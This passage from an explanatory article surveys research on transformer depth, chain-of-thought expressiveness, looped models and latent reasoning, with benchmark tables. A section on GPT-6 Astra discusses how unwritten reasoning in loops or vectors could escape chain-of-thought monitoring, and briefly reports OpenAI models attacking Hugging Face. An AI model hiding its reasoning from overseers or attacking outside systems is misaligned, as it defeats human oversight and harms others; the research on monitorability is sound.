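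The same doubling method works for graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route leads from one point to another. Many chains of inference have this form. If A implies B and B implies C, a route leads from A to C. The model first marks the direct links. It then marks every pair of points connected through a midpoint, which covers routes of up to two links, and later rounds cover up to four, eight and so on. A network of 64 points takes 30 layers. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or 262,144 for 64 points, and some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have. Both constructions idealise attention by assuming that a head can attend only to the best-matching positions.

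Widening the model is a poor substitute for adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

Written steps increase what a model can compute, and the increase depends on how many steps it writes. The results in the table come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), except that the second row uses a tighter bound from their later paper.

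| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer with fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every fixed-state task, including the cup game |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer that writes t tokens after an input of length n can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in t steps, but nothing that requires memory beyond the order of t + log n. Its numerical precision has to grow with log(n + t), and the positive results again idealise attention.

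The log n written steps in the second row seem to help less than log n extra layers, which would be enough for the cup game. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible texts of that length is only polynomial in n, so a shallow circuit can check all of them at once and pick the one the model would have written. Extra depth also has limits. A transformer whose depth grows only with log n probably can't solve systems of linear equations, but one that writes polynomially many steps can.

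### What training finds

All of these theorems are about whether suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) argues that existence is easy to establish and that what matters is whether a model can learn the solution. The theorems also don't show that everyday questions involve long chains of dependent steps. Many ask for a single fact, and others split into parts that a model can work on in parallel.

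Models trained on shuffling tasks often learn something close to the quick method. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models learn one of two algorithms. One resembles combining moves in pairs. The other first rules out half the possible arrangements based on whether the rearrangement is odd or even, then combines moves in a similar way.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much depth this takes in practice. In their version of the task, each move is one of the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model has to give the combined rearrangement so far. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed at 512, the results fit the line

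layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

which comes to about 13 layers for 64 moves. The 29-layer construction is therefore sufficient but wasteful. When they fixed the depth at six layers and varied the width instead, the length the models could handle grew very slowly. Extrapolating that trend, a six-layer model would need a width of about 26,000 to track 64 moves, and so over a thousand times as many parameters as the 13-layer one. They tested widths only up to 1,024, so the exact figure means little, but the comparison clearly favours depth.

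He and colleagues did even better on the same task. Their models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 moves. Since their longest inputs had 128 moves, the last figure may be too low.

These experiments supplied the correct running answer at every position during training, which ordinary text doesn't do. Training can fail without these answers. In *LTM* (2026), a small vision-language model was given an actual cup game with six cups and 5 to 20 swaps. It got 2.4% of test cases right when trained only on the final positions, and 97.9% when also trained on the individual swaps and intermediate positions. The model trained only on final positions reached just 12.5% or so on its own training examples, so it may have failed because of optimisation problems and not because the task was too deep.

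Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. One task tested by He and colleagues has 60 possible answers, and a shallow circuit can solve it perfectly. At 128 moves, their models without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right. The models had learned the part of the task that needs only counting and were guessing the rest.

### Depth against width

School-maths problems are closer to ordinary reasoning. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2024) generated problems in which dozens of quantities depend on one another, such as the number of grapes in each goat's cheese, and trained small models to write out the solutions. The model does the arithmetic in the written steps, but to decide which quantity to calculate first, it must work backwards from the question to everything the answer depends on. The solutions in the training data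 don't show this planning, so the model has to do it internally.

Ye's group compared models of different depths and widths. On problems that took 32 operations, longer than any in training, a model with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920 numbers got 27% right. A model with 20 layers and vectors of 576 numbers got 87% right with about half as many parameters. An 8-layer model with about as many parameters as the 20-layer one got 82%, so most of the gain came from the first few extra layers.

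The experimenters then trained simple classifiers on the vectors at each layer to detect whether the model had identified a quantity as necessary. The lower layers identified quantities close to the question in the chain of dependence, and the higher layers identified more distant ones. This fits the idea that the model plans layer by layer. Ye and colleagues add that a layer may perform more than one step, and that the model would need less depth if its training data included the backward planning as text. They also suggest that the scaling laws could miss the effect because maths is a tiny part of ordinary training text, so a model that is bad at it can still have a good average loss.

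Large pretrained models don't necessarily use their layers this way. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), models don't use deeper layers for later steps of an arithmetic problem than for earlier ones, which suggests that they aren't building one result on another. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies of questions that join two facts, in which the model correctly retrieved the linking fact but its higher layers often failed to use it. Adding layers to such a model may not help much.

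Allen-Zhu found the same weakness when the prompt contained both facts. He gave models the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. After training on a trillion tokens, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. Ordinary transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when he put 500 tokens of unrelated text around the facts. These models had 32 layers, far more than two steps should need. He recommends changing the data rather than the architecture, by including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining.

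### Answering without writing

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested released models on a task much like the cup game. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, the prompt lists a series of swaps, and the model has to give the final arrangement. Guessing succeeds one time in 24, or 4.2%. Without written steps, accuracy on two swaps rose with model size, from 9% for the smallest Qwen3 chat model to 58% for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four or more swaps, even the largest models were at chance. When the same 14-billion-parameter model wrote out every arrangement, it got 99.7% of 24-swap problems right.

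The models probably failed because ordinary training never taught them to combine swaps internally. The theorems can't explain the failure, because tracking four items lies inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only 13 layers for four swaps, and one of the models Xin tested has 32. Xin, an independent researcher, ran everything on a single small graphics processor and compressed the larger models to fit, but the gap between chance and near-perfect accuracy is too large for the compression to explain.

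He and colleagues let reasoning models write a chain of thought, then replaced it with filler and made the models answer immediately. This reduced the accuracy of four models on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, kept the most accuracy on MATH-500 but lost 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME exam.

He et al. regard the remaining accuracy as what one forward pass can solve, but some of it may come from memorisation, since another Qwen model had evidently memorised many MATH-500 problems. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because developers train these models to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy when they answer immediately may therefore understate what their layers could do with different training.

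The newest commercial models can do much more in one pass. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested them on arithmetic without letting them write any working. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, and all of them when the experimenters inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, which added no information about the problem. Filler like this gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, and later positions can attend to the results, but it doesn't add depth. Multiplication splits into parts that can run in parallel and lies inside TC0, so a high score doesn't contradict the theorems.

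Filler makes it harder to measure how much a model can do "in its head", because a longer prompt may improve the answer without any written reasoning. The effect of filler also varies between models. Some companies don't let users start the model's answer for it, which can bias the sample of responses, so the paper warns against using its scores to rank models. Success at multiplication is also weak evidence of success at the cup game, where the steps are harder to separate.

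### What written steps cost

In principle, ordinary transformers can get around the limits of a single forward pass by writing out intermediate steps, and models did this in Xin's experiments. To check that the models really used their written steps, Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's own working with a wrong one. The two 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models carried the error through to the answer in at least 97% of cases.

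But writing out the steps is slow, because the forward passes have to run one after another. Even at one token per swap, a 32-layer model would run 2,048 layers in sequence for 64 swaps, compared with 29 in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. In practice, the working takes more tokens. Xin's format repeats the swap and the full arrangement on every line, so at about 20 tokens a line, 64 swaps would take more than 1,200 tokens. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) notes that long reasoning raises both cost and delay, and that a shorter chain may only mean the model stopped sooner.

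Long chains can also go wrong. When He and colleagues described the 60-rearrangement task to Qwen3-32B in words, as a series of rotations of an object, the model got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight, even with no limit on how much it could write. Chains shorter than 512 tokens didn't help at all.

Training can shorten the written working only so far. He's theorems rule out compressing a long series of dependent steps into a fixed number of tokens. In practice, the small models needed even more written steps than the theorems require. Models that wrote the running result after every move solved the task, while those that skipped some moves stayed at chance. A four-layer model can track about 30 moves without writing anything, so combining a few moves between written steps should have been possible. The obstacle here was probably training again.

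Written reasoning is slow, but people can read it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind aim to measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a network can carry out without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits for the Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks. These limits depend only on the architecture, so a trained model may fall far short of them. Adding layers, or running the same layers more than once, would raise the limits.

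## Does running the same layers more than once improve reasoning?

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, date back to 2018, but they drew wide attention in September 2026, when the press reported that OpenAI had used the design in GPT-6 Astra. Repeating layers adds depth and computation but no parameters, so the fair comparison is again with an ordinary model that uses as much computation.

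### How a looped transformer works

Many recent looped models have three parts. In the version that Schwethelm and colleagues tested, each token's vector goes through these steps:

1. Two entry layers run once and prepare the vector.
2. A shared block of layers runs r times, each time on the output of its previous pass.
3. Two exit layers run once and produce the prediction of the next token.

If the shared block has four layers and r is 4, the model stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers but runs 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20, so its effective depth is 20.

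Before each pass, the model also mixes the entry layers' output back into the vector, so the block has access to the original input. When Schwethelm's group left this step out of a small model, the model learned almost nothing (its validation loss was 7.40, compared with 2.79 with it). Some looped models omit this step, including Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that Sebastian Raschka describes in a September 2026 article on looping.

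Engineers can fix the number of passes or let the model vary it from token to token. In the Universal Transformer (2018), after each pass, a small trained function gives each token a probability of stopping. The model adds up these probabilities and stops processing the token once the total exceeds a threshold. In one version of Mixture-of-Recursions (2025), a small router uses each token's vector to assign it one, two or three passes at the start. A third design compares the next-token predictions after successive passes and stops when they barely differ.

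Stopping early should save computation on easy tokens, but graphics processors work on many texts at once, which is harder when tokens finish at different times. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, has a learned exit gate, but Raschka found that the released code seems to compute every pass before picking an output.

Looping saves parameters but not KV cache. A token's vector has changed by the second pass, so the same layer computes new keys and values, and the model has to store both sets. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice and needs as much cache as a 44-layer model. Sharing one set between the two passes halved its cache but made the model worse.

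More passes require much more computation and memory. Schwethelm's group calculated that if a 20-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters ran its middle 16 layers eight times, it would run 132 layers in total and use 6.4 times as much computation per token. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could serve only 16 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once, down from 105.

### From the Universal Transformer to Nanbeige

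The Universal Transformer repeated a single layer. Huginn (2025) has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of four layers, which sits between two entry layers and two exit layers. Its developers trained it on 800 billion tokens with a random number of passes through the block, so that users could later choose 8, 32 or 64. With 32 passes, its eight layers have an effective depth of 132.

Raschka reports that Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, largely levels off after about eight passes, while its scores on school maths and short programming tasks keep rising. We would expect this if extra passes helped with problems that take several steps, but the pattern doesn't show that looping was the best use of the computation.

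Ouro (2025) comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It runs its entire stack of layers four times, so the larger model, which has 48 layers, does 192 layers of computation per token. Huginn and Ouro match much larger ordinary models on reasoning tests. But they use far more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of repeating layers from the effect of the extra computation.

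Nanbeige4.2-3B runs the same layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass brought only a small improvement and made training slower and less stable. They also found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary model that was already trained.

In principle, a looped model could run more passes on a hard question than it used in training, but so far this has not worked well. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, Ouro's developers reported no gains beyond the trained depth. Prairie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes during training and found that the benefit levels off at about the average number used in training. In tasks like the cup game, the depth a model needs grows with the length of the input, so a model that can't go deeper than it did in training will eventually fail on longer games.

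### How much is a repeated layer worth?

Schwethelm's group trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per forward pass. Some were ordinary transformers, and the others ran a shared block two, four or eight times. The more often the block repeated, the fewer layers it had, so models of the same width did almost the same computation per token. The group then fitted a single law to all the results:

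L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the validation loss and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. A, B, α and β are constants fitted along with E.

The exponent φ measures how useful the repeats are. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and the extra passes would not help at all if it were 0. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

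Take the model with r = 4. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, four passes through its four-layer block are worth about 7.6 distinct layers. Adding the four entry and exit layers gives 11.6. The model therefore stores 8 layers, pays for 20 and performs as if it had 11.6, or 58% of 20. If the ordinary model has a billion parameters, this gives the group's figures mentioned earlier, 410 million stored and 580 million in effect. (The first is slightly more than 40% of a billion because the step that mixes the input back in has parameters of its own.)

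The table gives the same calculation for each design, along with its validation loss at the largest budget in the main experiment.

| Passes through the shared block | Layers stored | Layers run | Worth in distinct layers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.311 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 | 2.340 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 | 2.362 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 | 2.403 |

More repetition led to a higher loss at every budget, and training longer doesn't seem to close the gap. In another pair of runs with about 20 times as much computation, the loss of the model with four passes was still 0.061 higher than the ordinary model's, within the 0.05 to 0.08 range that the group had measured before.

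But φ depends on the design and on how the model learns. Many developers save computation by calculating the training adjustments from only the last few passes. When Schwethelm's group did this, training took about 30% less computation per token. They used the saved computation to train on more text, and the loss fell, but φ dropped from 0.45 to 0.38 (the baseline differs slightly because these tests used only the four smaller budgets). The extra text improved the models even though each pass had become less useful, so the lower loss didn't mean that the loop had improved.

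Another change, called hyperconnections, raised φ to 0.65. The model carries two versions of the vector from pass to pass and learns how to mix them. With this change, the two-pass model matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets. But the ordinary model didn't have hyperconnections, which might have improved it too.

These results measure how well the models predict ordinary text, and they provide little evidence about reasoning. When Schwethelm's group fitted the law to separate kinds of task, φ was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for questions about a given passage, so looping does less harm on those tasks than the overall loss suggests. On maths problems and variable lookups like those of Saunshi's group, results differed no more between designs than between repeated runs of the same design. Saunshi's group did find an advantage in maths, but they trained on 250 billion tokens,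 over five times as many as Schwethelm's group used in their largest runs. The smaller models may have been too weak at maths for any difference to appear.

### What changes when the parameters match too

At four passes, the looped models in these experiments had about 41% as many parameters as the ordinary ones. They may have done worse because they had fewer parameters, not because they were looped. In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore matched the two kinds of model on computation, parameters and KV cache at the same time.

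They could do this because they used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's feed-forward blocks, called experts (eight in this case). Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly any computation.

One of the ordinary models from Wang's group has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. In the looped version, the middle six layers run twice, which makes 18 layers per forward pass. To offset the added computation, the group narrowed the vectors to 1,056 numbers. This also shrank every expert, so they raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to recover the lost parameters, and they adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. The looped model has 2.9% more computation per token, 0.4% more parameters and a cache within 4% of the original's size.

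The group chose this design by comparing small models with fewer experts. Two passes gave a loss of 1.926, compared with 1.945 for the ordinary model. Three and four passes gave 1.939 and 1.936, better than no looping but worse than two passes, because each further pass required a narrower model. An ordinary model with 18 separate layers, matched in the same way, did worse than the one with 12, so the looped model's advantage can't come from depth alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that shared layers are easier to train because each one gets a training signal from both passes, but they didn't test this.

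They then trained pairs of models at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and the looped model had the lower loss at every size. Curves fitted to the results suggest that looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of the training computation needed to reach a given loss. These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 4% to 14% for the smallest saving and 8% to 28% for the largest.

These savings are gains of 1.07-fold to 1.22-fold in the terms used earlier for algorithmic progress. That makes looping comparable to the many small improvements that Gundlach's group measured, and far less important than the switch to transformers. Looping would matter more if the gain grew with scale, and there are some signs that it does. The estimated saving was 7% to 10% at a budget of 10^20 operations and 15% to 18% at 10^21. But the uncertainty intervals overlap, and when Wang's group extrapolated the curves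 to 10^22, beyond the range of their experiments, two of the three intervals extended to zero.

Equal computation doesn't guarantee equal speed either, because repeated layers have to run one after another. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) matched training time instead. According to *SMELT*, Gao and colleagues trained models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, repeated each layer separately, and also found that looping helped and two passes were best.

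### Why the two verdicts differ

The most likely reason is the number of parameters. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose results *SMELT* also summarises, compared looped mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones that used the same computation and cache but had more parameters. The looped models had a higher loss. They had looped the whole stack, which isn't the best choice, but when Wang's group did the same and restored the number of parameters, the looped model beat the ordinary one. This suggests that looping does better when the parameters are restored, but it isn't proof, because the two groups' experiments differ in other ways.

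Mixture-of-experts models may also suit looping better than dense models, because the router can choose different experts on the second pass. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so both passes apply the same weights. In the sparsest models that Wang's group trained, only two or three of the eight experts a token used on the first pass were used again on the second. But the change of experts can't be the whole explanation, because looping also helped in their least sparse models, where nearly all eight experts were the same on both passes.

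Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, tested the effect of sparsity more directly. They work at Meta and trained models with different numbers of experts and between one and eight passes. They found that the benefit of looping has a ceiling. Their law replaces the number of parameters N with an effective number:

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

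R is the number of passes and N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated block. With one pass, the added term is zero. As R grows, the term approaches κ₁ × N_loop but never exceeds it, and κ₂ determines how many passes it takes to get close. In a mixture of experts, both constants increase with sparsity, so more experts raise this limit, and the model needs more passes to get close to it.

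By contrast, the r^0.46 in Schwethelm and colleagues' law grows without limit as the number of passes, r, increases. Chen and colleagues fitted both forms to dense models with up to eight passes, then used them to predict the loss with 16. The typical error was 0.031 for the power of r and 0.009 for the form with a ceiling. Schwethelm and colleagues offer their formula only as an approximation for small numbers of passes, so this doesn't contradict their result.

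For a fixed amount of training computation, the law from Chen's group predicts that looping is better when memory is tight and that adding experts is better when it isn't. With 3 gigabytes for the parameters, the best design runs its shared block twice, while with 10 gigabytes it doesn't loop. The 10-gigabyte result seems to conflict with *SMELT*, where looping helped even with plenty of parameters. But Chen and colleagues ignore any improvement smaller than their law's error, which could hide an advantage as small as the one Wang's group measured.

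### Long texts and worked examples

Wang's group found that, at a budget of 10^21 operations, looping saved about 20% on computer code and 15% on web pages. The average improvement from looping was also 1.52 times as large on documents of more than 256 tokens as on shorter ones. The same ratio was 0.88 for adding experts and 0.98 for enlarging an ordinary model, so neither helped more with long documents.

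Looped models also made better use of examples in the prompt. On 16 kinds of task, their average lead over ordinary models was 0.9 percentage points without examples and 1.9 points with one, and it stayed at that level with up to eight. In one of these tasks, the model has to close nested brackets in the right order. Neither kind of model could do this without examples, but with 32 examples the looped models got 29.8% right and the ordinary ones 26.4%.

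To see what the second pass does, the researchers examined the attention head that mattered most for the bracket task in their largest looped model. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant, the head often puts most of its weight on the first token of the text. On the first pass, this head put 60% of its weight on the first token and 24% on the answers in the examples. On the second pass, it put 2% on the first token and 85% on the answers. In this case, the first pass seems to have produced the information the head needed to locate the answers.

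On ordinary text, nearly all heads showed the same shift in attention away from the first token. Otherwise, the second pass attended to many of the same tokens as the first and changed each vector in a similar direction, but by a larger amount. These results don't prove that the shift in attention causes the better scores, and Wang's group leave the cause open.

### Better reasoning without more knowledge

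Saunshi's group found that a looped model could be worse at predicting text but better at maths than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. A plausible explanation is that looping adds computation but no room to store facts. Predicting general text depends heavily on stored facts, while solving a maths problem depends more on combining the information given in the problem.

*Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka summarises, tested separately how the "virtual" depth gained by repeating layers affects storage and reasoning. Repeating layers barely changed how much information a model could memorise, while adding parameters increased it. Repeating layers did improve results on multi-step maths problems.

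In a trillion-token experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a looped mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one about twice its size, using the same training computation for both.

| | Larger ordinary model | Looped, 3 passes | Looped, 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Relative computation per token in use | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles) | 29.8 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
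| GSM8K (school maths) | 42.9 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.9 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 39.8 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.0 | 46.7 |

The looped model did about as well as the larger model on the two reasoning tests, with less than half the parameters, but did much worse on trivia. Part of the trivia gap may be due to the looped model training on only about half as much text (3 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion).

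Chen's group also point out that users can choose the number of passes, and that the average score rises from 36.6 with one pass to 46.9 with five. The one-pass score is a little misleading, because this model learned to use several passes and stopping after one leaves its computation unfinished. An ordinary model of the same size, trained to answer after one pass, would probably score higher than 36.6.

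*SMELT* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its looped models scored about one percentage point higher on tests, on average, than their lower loss would predict. In the largest models, this extra gain was 1.9 points for symbolic problems and 0.1 for world knowledge, but in the next size down, common-sense questions benefited most.

If looping helps reasoning more than it helps prediction, choosing a design by its loss could miss the one that reasons best. In Saunshi's experiments, repeating the whole stack gave the better maths score, and repeating only the middle layers gave no advantage. Wang's group chose to loop the middle half because it gave the lowest loss. In one of their two comparisons, it had the lowest average test score of all the looped models, 29.7, compared with 31.8 for looping two-thirds of the layers. They trained each version only once, so the difference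 may be due to chance. Nobody seems to have searched for the looping design that reasons best.

### GPT-6 Astra and readable reasoning

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement neither confirms nor rules out looping, because a model could be made 50% deeper either by running the middle half of its layers twice or by adding 50% more layers. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops some layers, though he noted in early September that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

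In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, Kahn (2026) treats Astra's looping as a fact and writes that, in some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The matched comparisons described above don't support savings that large, and the best-controlled estimate of the saving in training computation is 6.8% to 18.0%. The larger figures may come from confusing computation with the number of parameters, which looping can roughly halve. If Astra does use loops, they are unlikely to explain much of its lead. Raschka gives most of the credit to better training methods and data.

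The reports worried safety researchers because the passes of a loop exchange vectors, which people can't read the way they read a chain of thought. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that companies introduced written reasoning to make models more capable, and that it was only by luck that it also let people check what the models were thinking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators relied on such text to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, fears that other companies will go further even if OpenAI doesn't. One counterargument is that the number of unwritten steps depends on total depth, so 100 layers run twice allow no more of them than 200 separate layers. A looped model also still writes out a chain of thought. Astra's safety report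 says that its reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but mainly because the written reasoning is shorter and less informative, which Raschka thinks could happen in any more capable model. The counterargument is convincing for a model only twice as deep as GPT-4, but not for one that runs its layers 50 times, and looping makes such a model easier to build because the extra depth needs no extra parameters. For now, companies have little reason to build one, since two passes did best in the matched tests and the gains from further passes level off, but a better loop design could change that.

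## Do other changes of architecture improve reasoning?

A loop sends a vector back through the layers while the model is still working on one token. Once the model has picked the token, it discards the vector at the top of the stack. Later positions can still read the keys and values that the layers stored, but only the token goes back in at the bottom. In a model from Microsoft researchers, discussed below, the top vector has 1,536 numbers, while a token chosen from the vocabulary of about 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. Several designs try to carry more of the computation forward.

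### Vectors in place of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tested the most radical of these designs, Coconut, on the small model GPT-2. At each reasoning step, the model takes the vector from its top layer, called a continuous thought, and uses it directly as the next input instead of converting it to a token. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to words for the answer.

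An ordinary model has never received such inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Hao's group trained GPT-2 in stages. In the first stage, the model wrote out every step of its reasoning, and each later stage replaced one more written step with one or more vectors. The training scored only the remaining text, so the vectors had no targets of their own and only had to make the following words easier to predict.

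The main test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles made of statements like "every A is a B", in which the model has to find a chain of statements that leads to the right conclusion. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, it often invented a link or followed a real chain to the wrong place. Coconut made fewer of these mistakes, and its accuracy rose as vectors replaced more of the written steps. The group also interrupted the model partway and looked at which concepts it would have named next. Early on, the probability was spread over several concepts. They took this as a sign of breadth-first search, in which a program follows all the branches at once and drops the bad ones later, whereas a written step has to commit to one branch. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) gives theoretical support for this idea, arguing that reasoning in vectors allows more efficient parallel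 computation than writing out the steps.

But Coconut differs from the model it is compared with in both its vectors and its staged training. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They put a third model through the same stages but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of Coconut's vectors, so the result of one step never became the input to the next. They also deleted the thoughts when testing the trained models.

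| GPT-2 trained with | Graph puzzles | Thoughts deleted | School maths | Thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Same stages, fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph puzzles, nearly all of Coconut's lead over written steps comes from the training. The control gets most of that lead without feeding any vectors back, and Coconut does just as well with its thoughts removed. The supposed signature of breadth-first search also appeared in the control, and it reversed when the experimenters disturbed the order of the training stages but kept the vectors.

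On school maths, by contrast, the vectors add about nine points over the control, and Coconut's performance collapses without them, so it does compute something in them. It still does worse than a model that writes out its reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that this is because vectors keep several paths open, which was supposed to help, while arithmetic needs one exact value. That may be right, but when Aswal's group decoded the vectors on maths problems, they found little sign of several candidates at once.

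Adding more vectors doesn't seem to help either. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 33% as the number of vectors rose from 6 to 21, while its speed advantage shrank from 3.1× to 1.4×.

### The gap in larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and methods of this kind have done worse in bigger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compared written steps with the strongest earlier vector method in its main comparison (CODI with SIM-CoT, which trains the vectors to encode the written steps) and with a new design, LOTUS. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's school-maths problems.

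| Model | Written steps | Earlier vector method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

LOTUS combines vectors with looping. It places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of the solution. The model runs its whole stack of layers over these positions six times, and each position can use its own result from the previous run and the results of the positions before it. In training, the final vector at each position has to predict its own word of the written solution. In use, the model answers from the vectors without turning them into words.

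Both the word targets and the repeated runs improve the score. Without the targets, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.3%, slightly above the earlier method. With the targets, it scored 14.6% after two runs and 52.6% after four. We would expect such a steep rise if later steps of a solution need the results of earlier ones. Using several positions per step also helps, since a version with only one scored 49.7%.

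LOTUS finished its "thinking" 2.5 times as fast as the model that wrote short equations. When the written steps were full sentences, it was 6.9 times as fast and about as accurate (68.1% compared with 68.4%). LOTUS saves time but not computation. Its six runs over 150 positions process 900 positions in total, probably far more than a short written solution takes, but a graphics processor can handle the 150 positions in each run together.

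So the gap isn't inevitable, at least up to 3 billion parameters. But LOTUS hasn't been shown to handle problems of open-ended length. It learned from 385,000 examples with worked solutions, and its six blocks suit GSM8K, where 99% of solutions have at most six steps. A seventh run lowered its score slightly. A model that reasons in writing can keep writing, and the hard problems companies build such models for may take thousands of tokens.

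### Keeping the word and adding the vector

The Full-Bandwidth Transformer (FBT) is less radical. The model writes tokens as usual, but each new input also contains the top vector from the previous position. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, who did the work at Microsoft, combine the two like this:

next input = (W₁ × previous top vector) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token's embedding)

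W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The token therefore controls how much of each number in the vector is kept.

In an ordinary transformer, a low layer can read only what equally low layers computed at earlier positions, even though the higher layers' results for those positions already exist. Feedback gives the bottom layer a summary from the top of the stack. Wang's group tested this by asking the model to remember a value from early in a text and training simple classifiers to find it in the last token's input. The classifiers found it every time with feedback but were close to chance without it, because the last token was always a colon. The group warns that this shows the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it.

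Training is difficult because each position can now be processed only after the one before. Wang and colleagues approximate the chain by running the whole text through the model two or three times and shifting the top vectors one position to the right between runs. To limit the extra computation, they do this only in the last quarter of pretraining, which raises total computation by 28%. When trained only on batches with one or two runs, the model became unstable if the feedback continued for longer than in training. Using three runs for 3% of batches fixed this for a model trained on 200 billion tokens, but one trained on 400 billion needed a fourth run or more three-run batches.

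Wang's group trained models with a billion parameters. These are the results after instruction tuning, for the version with 28% extra computation:

| | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | FBT, feedback off | FBT, feedback on | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
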